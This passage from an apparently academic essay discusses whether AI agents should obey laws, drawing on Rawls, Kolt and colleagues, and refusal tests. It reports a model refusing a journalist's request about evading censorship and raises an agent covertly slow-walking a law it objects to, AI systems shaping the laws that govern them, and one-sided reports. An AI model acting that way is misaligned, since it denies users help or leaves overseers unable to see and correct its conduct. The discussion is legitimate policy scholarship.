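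Uniform obedience is dangerous as well. When a parliament orders something terrible, some human officials will resign or tell a newspaper, while a single obedient model could carry out the order in every office. This risk supports a narrow exception for plain violations, tested extensively before anyone relies on it. Real models would be less uniform than in the example, since the copyright test shows that one model can obey the law in some trials and break it in others.

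Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators also expect people to enforce laws only partially, and that a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit might delay someone in a medical emergency. The widow Feinberg describes, who lost her pension because she posted a form a day late, is a similar case. A human clerk might have backdated the form. An agent that applied the deadline perfectly would reject every widow who missed it, so a law within the permitted range could produce many more unjust results than legislators expected. The legislature should then write exceptions into the law, or let agents refer hard cases to a person authorized to make an exception.

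Unlike most citizens, a model may work under a hundred legislatures, some of which were never freely elected. Rawls's argument for compliance assumes a nearly just society, so it gives an agent no reason to enforce a dictator's censorship law. There may still be other reasons to obey, such as the danger to a user who gets caught. In one of the *Blind Refusal* cases, a journalist working under authoritarian censorship asked for help evading it. One model gave useful advice, and another refused the same request.

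Kolt and colleagues mention the possibility of aligning AI systems with international human rights where national law violates them. This works well for the deleted voters, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls for universal and equal suffrage. It works less well for disputes about economic systems, because the declaration also protects property against arbitrary seizure, and a citizen who agrees with Tomasi might say that buying out the banks violates that protection. An agent would still have to separate the clear cases from the disputed ones.

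Legislatures have not decided most of what AI systems do. A model may help a student choose a career or explain a war to a child, and the law gives little guidance on how to do either. Kolt and colleagues accept that law covers only a small part of a community's values. In these matters a developer has no legislature to defer to, and Rawls's account of legislation does not make the developer's choices just. It would not be enough for the developer to treat its own rules as one option within a range, because nobody has authorised it to choose for the public.

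### Complying while reporting the case against a law

Rawls holds that citizens can comply with a law without submitting their judgment to the majority's. An AI system could similarly apply a law and, when asked, explain what is wrong with it.

Suppose parliament adopts the larger benefit, with home inspections and a public list of names. An AI agent in the benefits office schedules the inspections as the law requires. When a legislator asks how the policy is working, the agent reports that 3,000 people stopped claiming after the office published the list. It sets out the case for the larger benefit and the case for the smaller one without inspections, since reasonable legislators could prefer either. It should not call the policy unjust merely because the alternative is better for self-respect.

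The flat school charge needs a different answer, because citizens disagree about whether it is in the range of just laws. The agent could say that the charge is unjust by the difference principle and just by the principle of a guaranteed minimum, and then give the figures for unskilled workers. Both statements can be true, and the agent can make them without choosing a theory of justice. It must also collect the charge properly, because if it objected and then collected slowly, it would be overriding the law without admitting it.

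Existing tests give some reason to think models can separate the two tasks. In *Blind Refusal*, models often discussed what was wrong with a rule but still refused to help the user break it. Pattison and colleagues treat this as a failure because the rules did not deserve compliance. The same separation would be useful with a law that does deserve compliance. But neither their test nor the copyright test was designed to measure whether a model can comply with a law and also report the objections to it fairly.

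A model's reports may also influence the next vote. If millions of people ask one model about the flat charge and it leaves out the best argument on one side, many of them will make the same mistake, like the legislators who all relied on one misleading forecast. Kolt and colleagues describe a related danger, in which AI systems help write the laws that are supposed to govern them. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping consequential decisions with people. An agent that reports on the laws it applies therefore has a reason to give the evidence and the arguments on each side, and to leave the verdict to the people who can vote.
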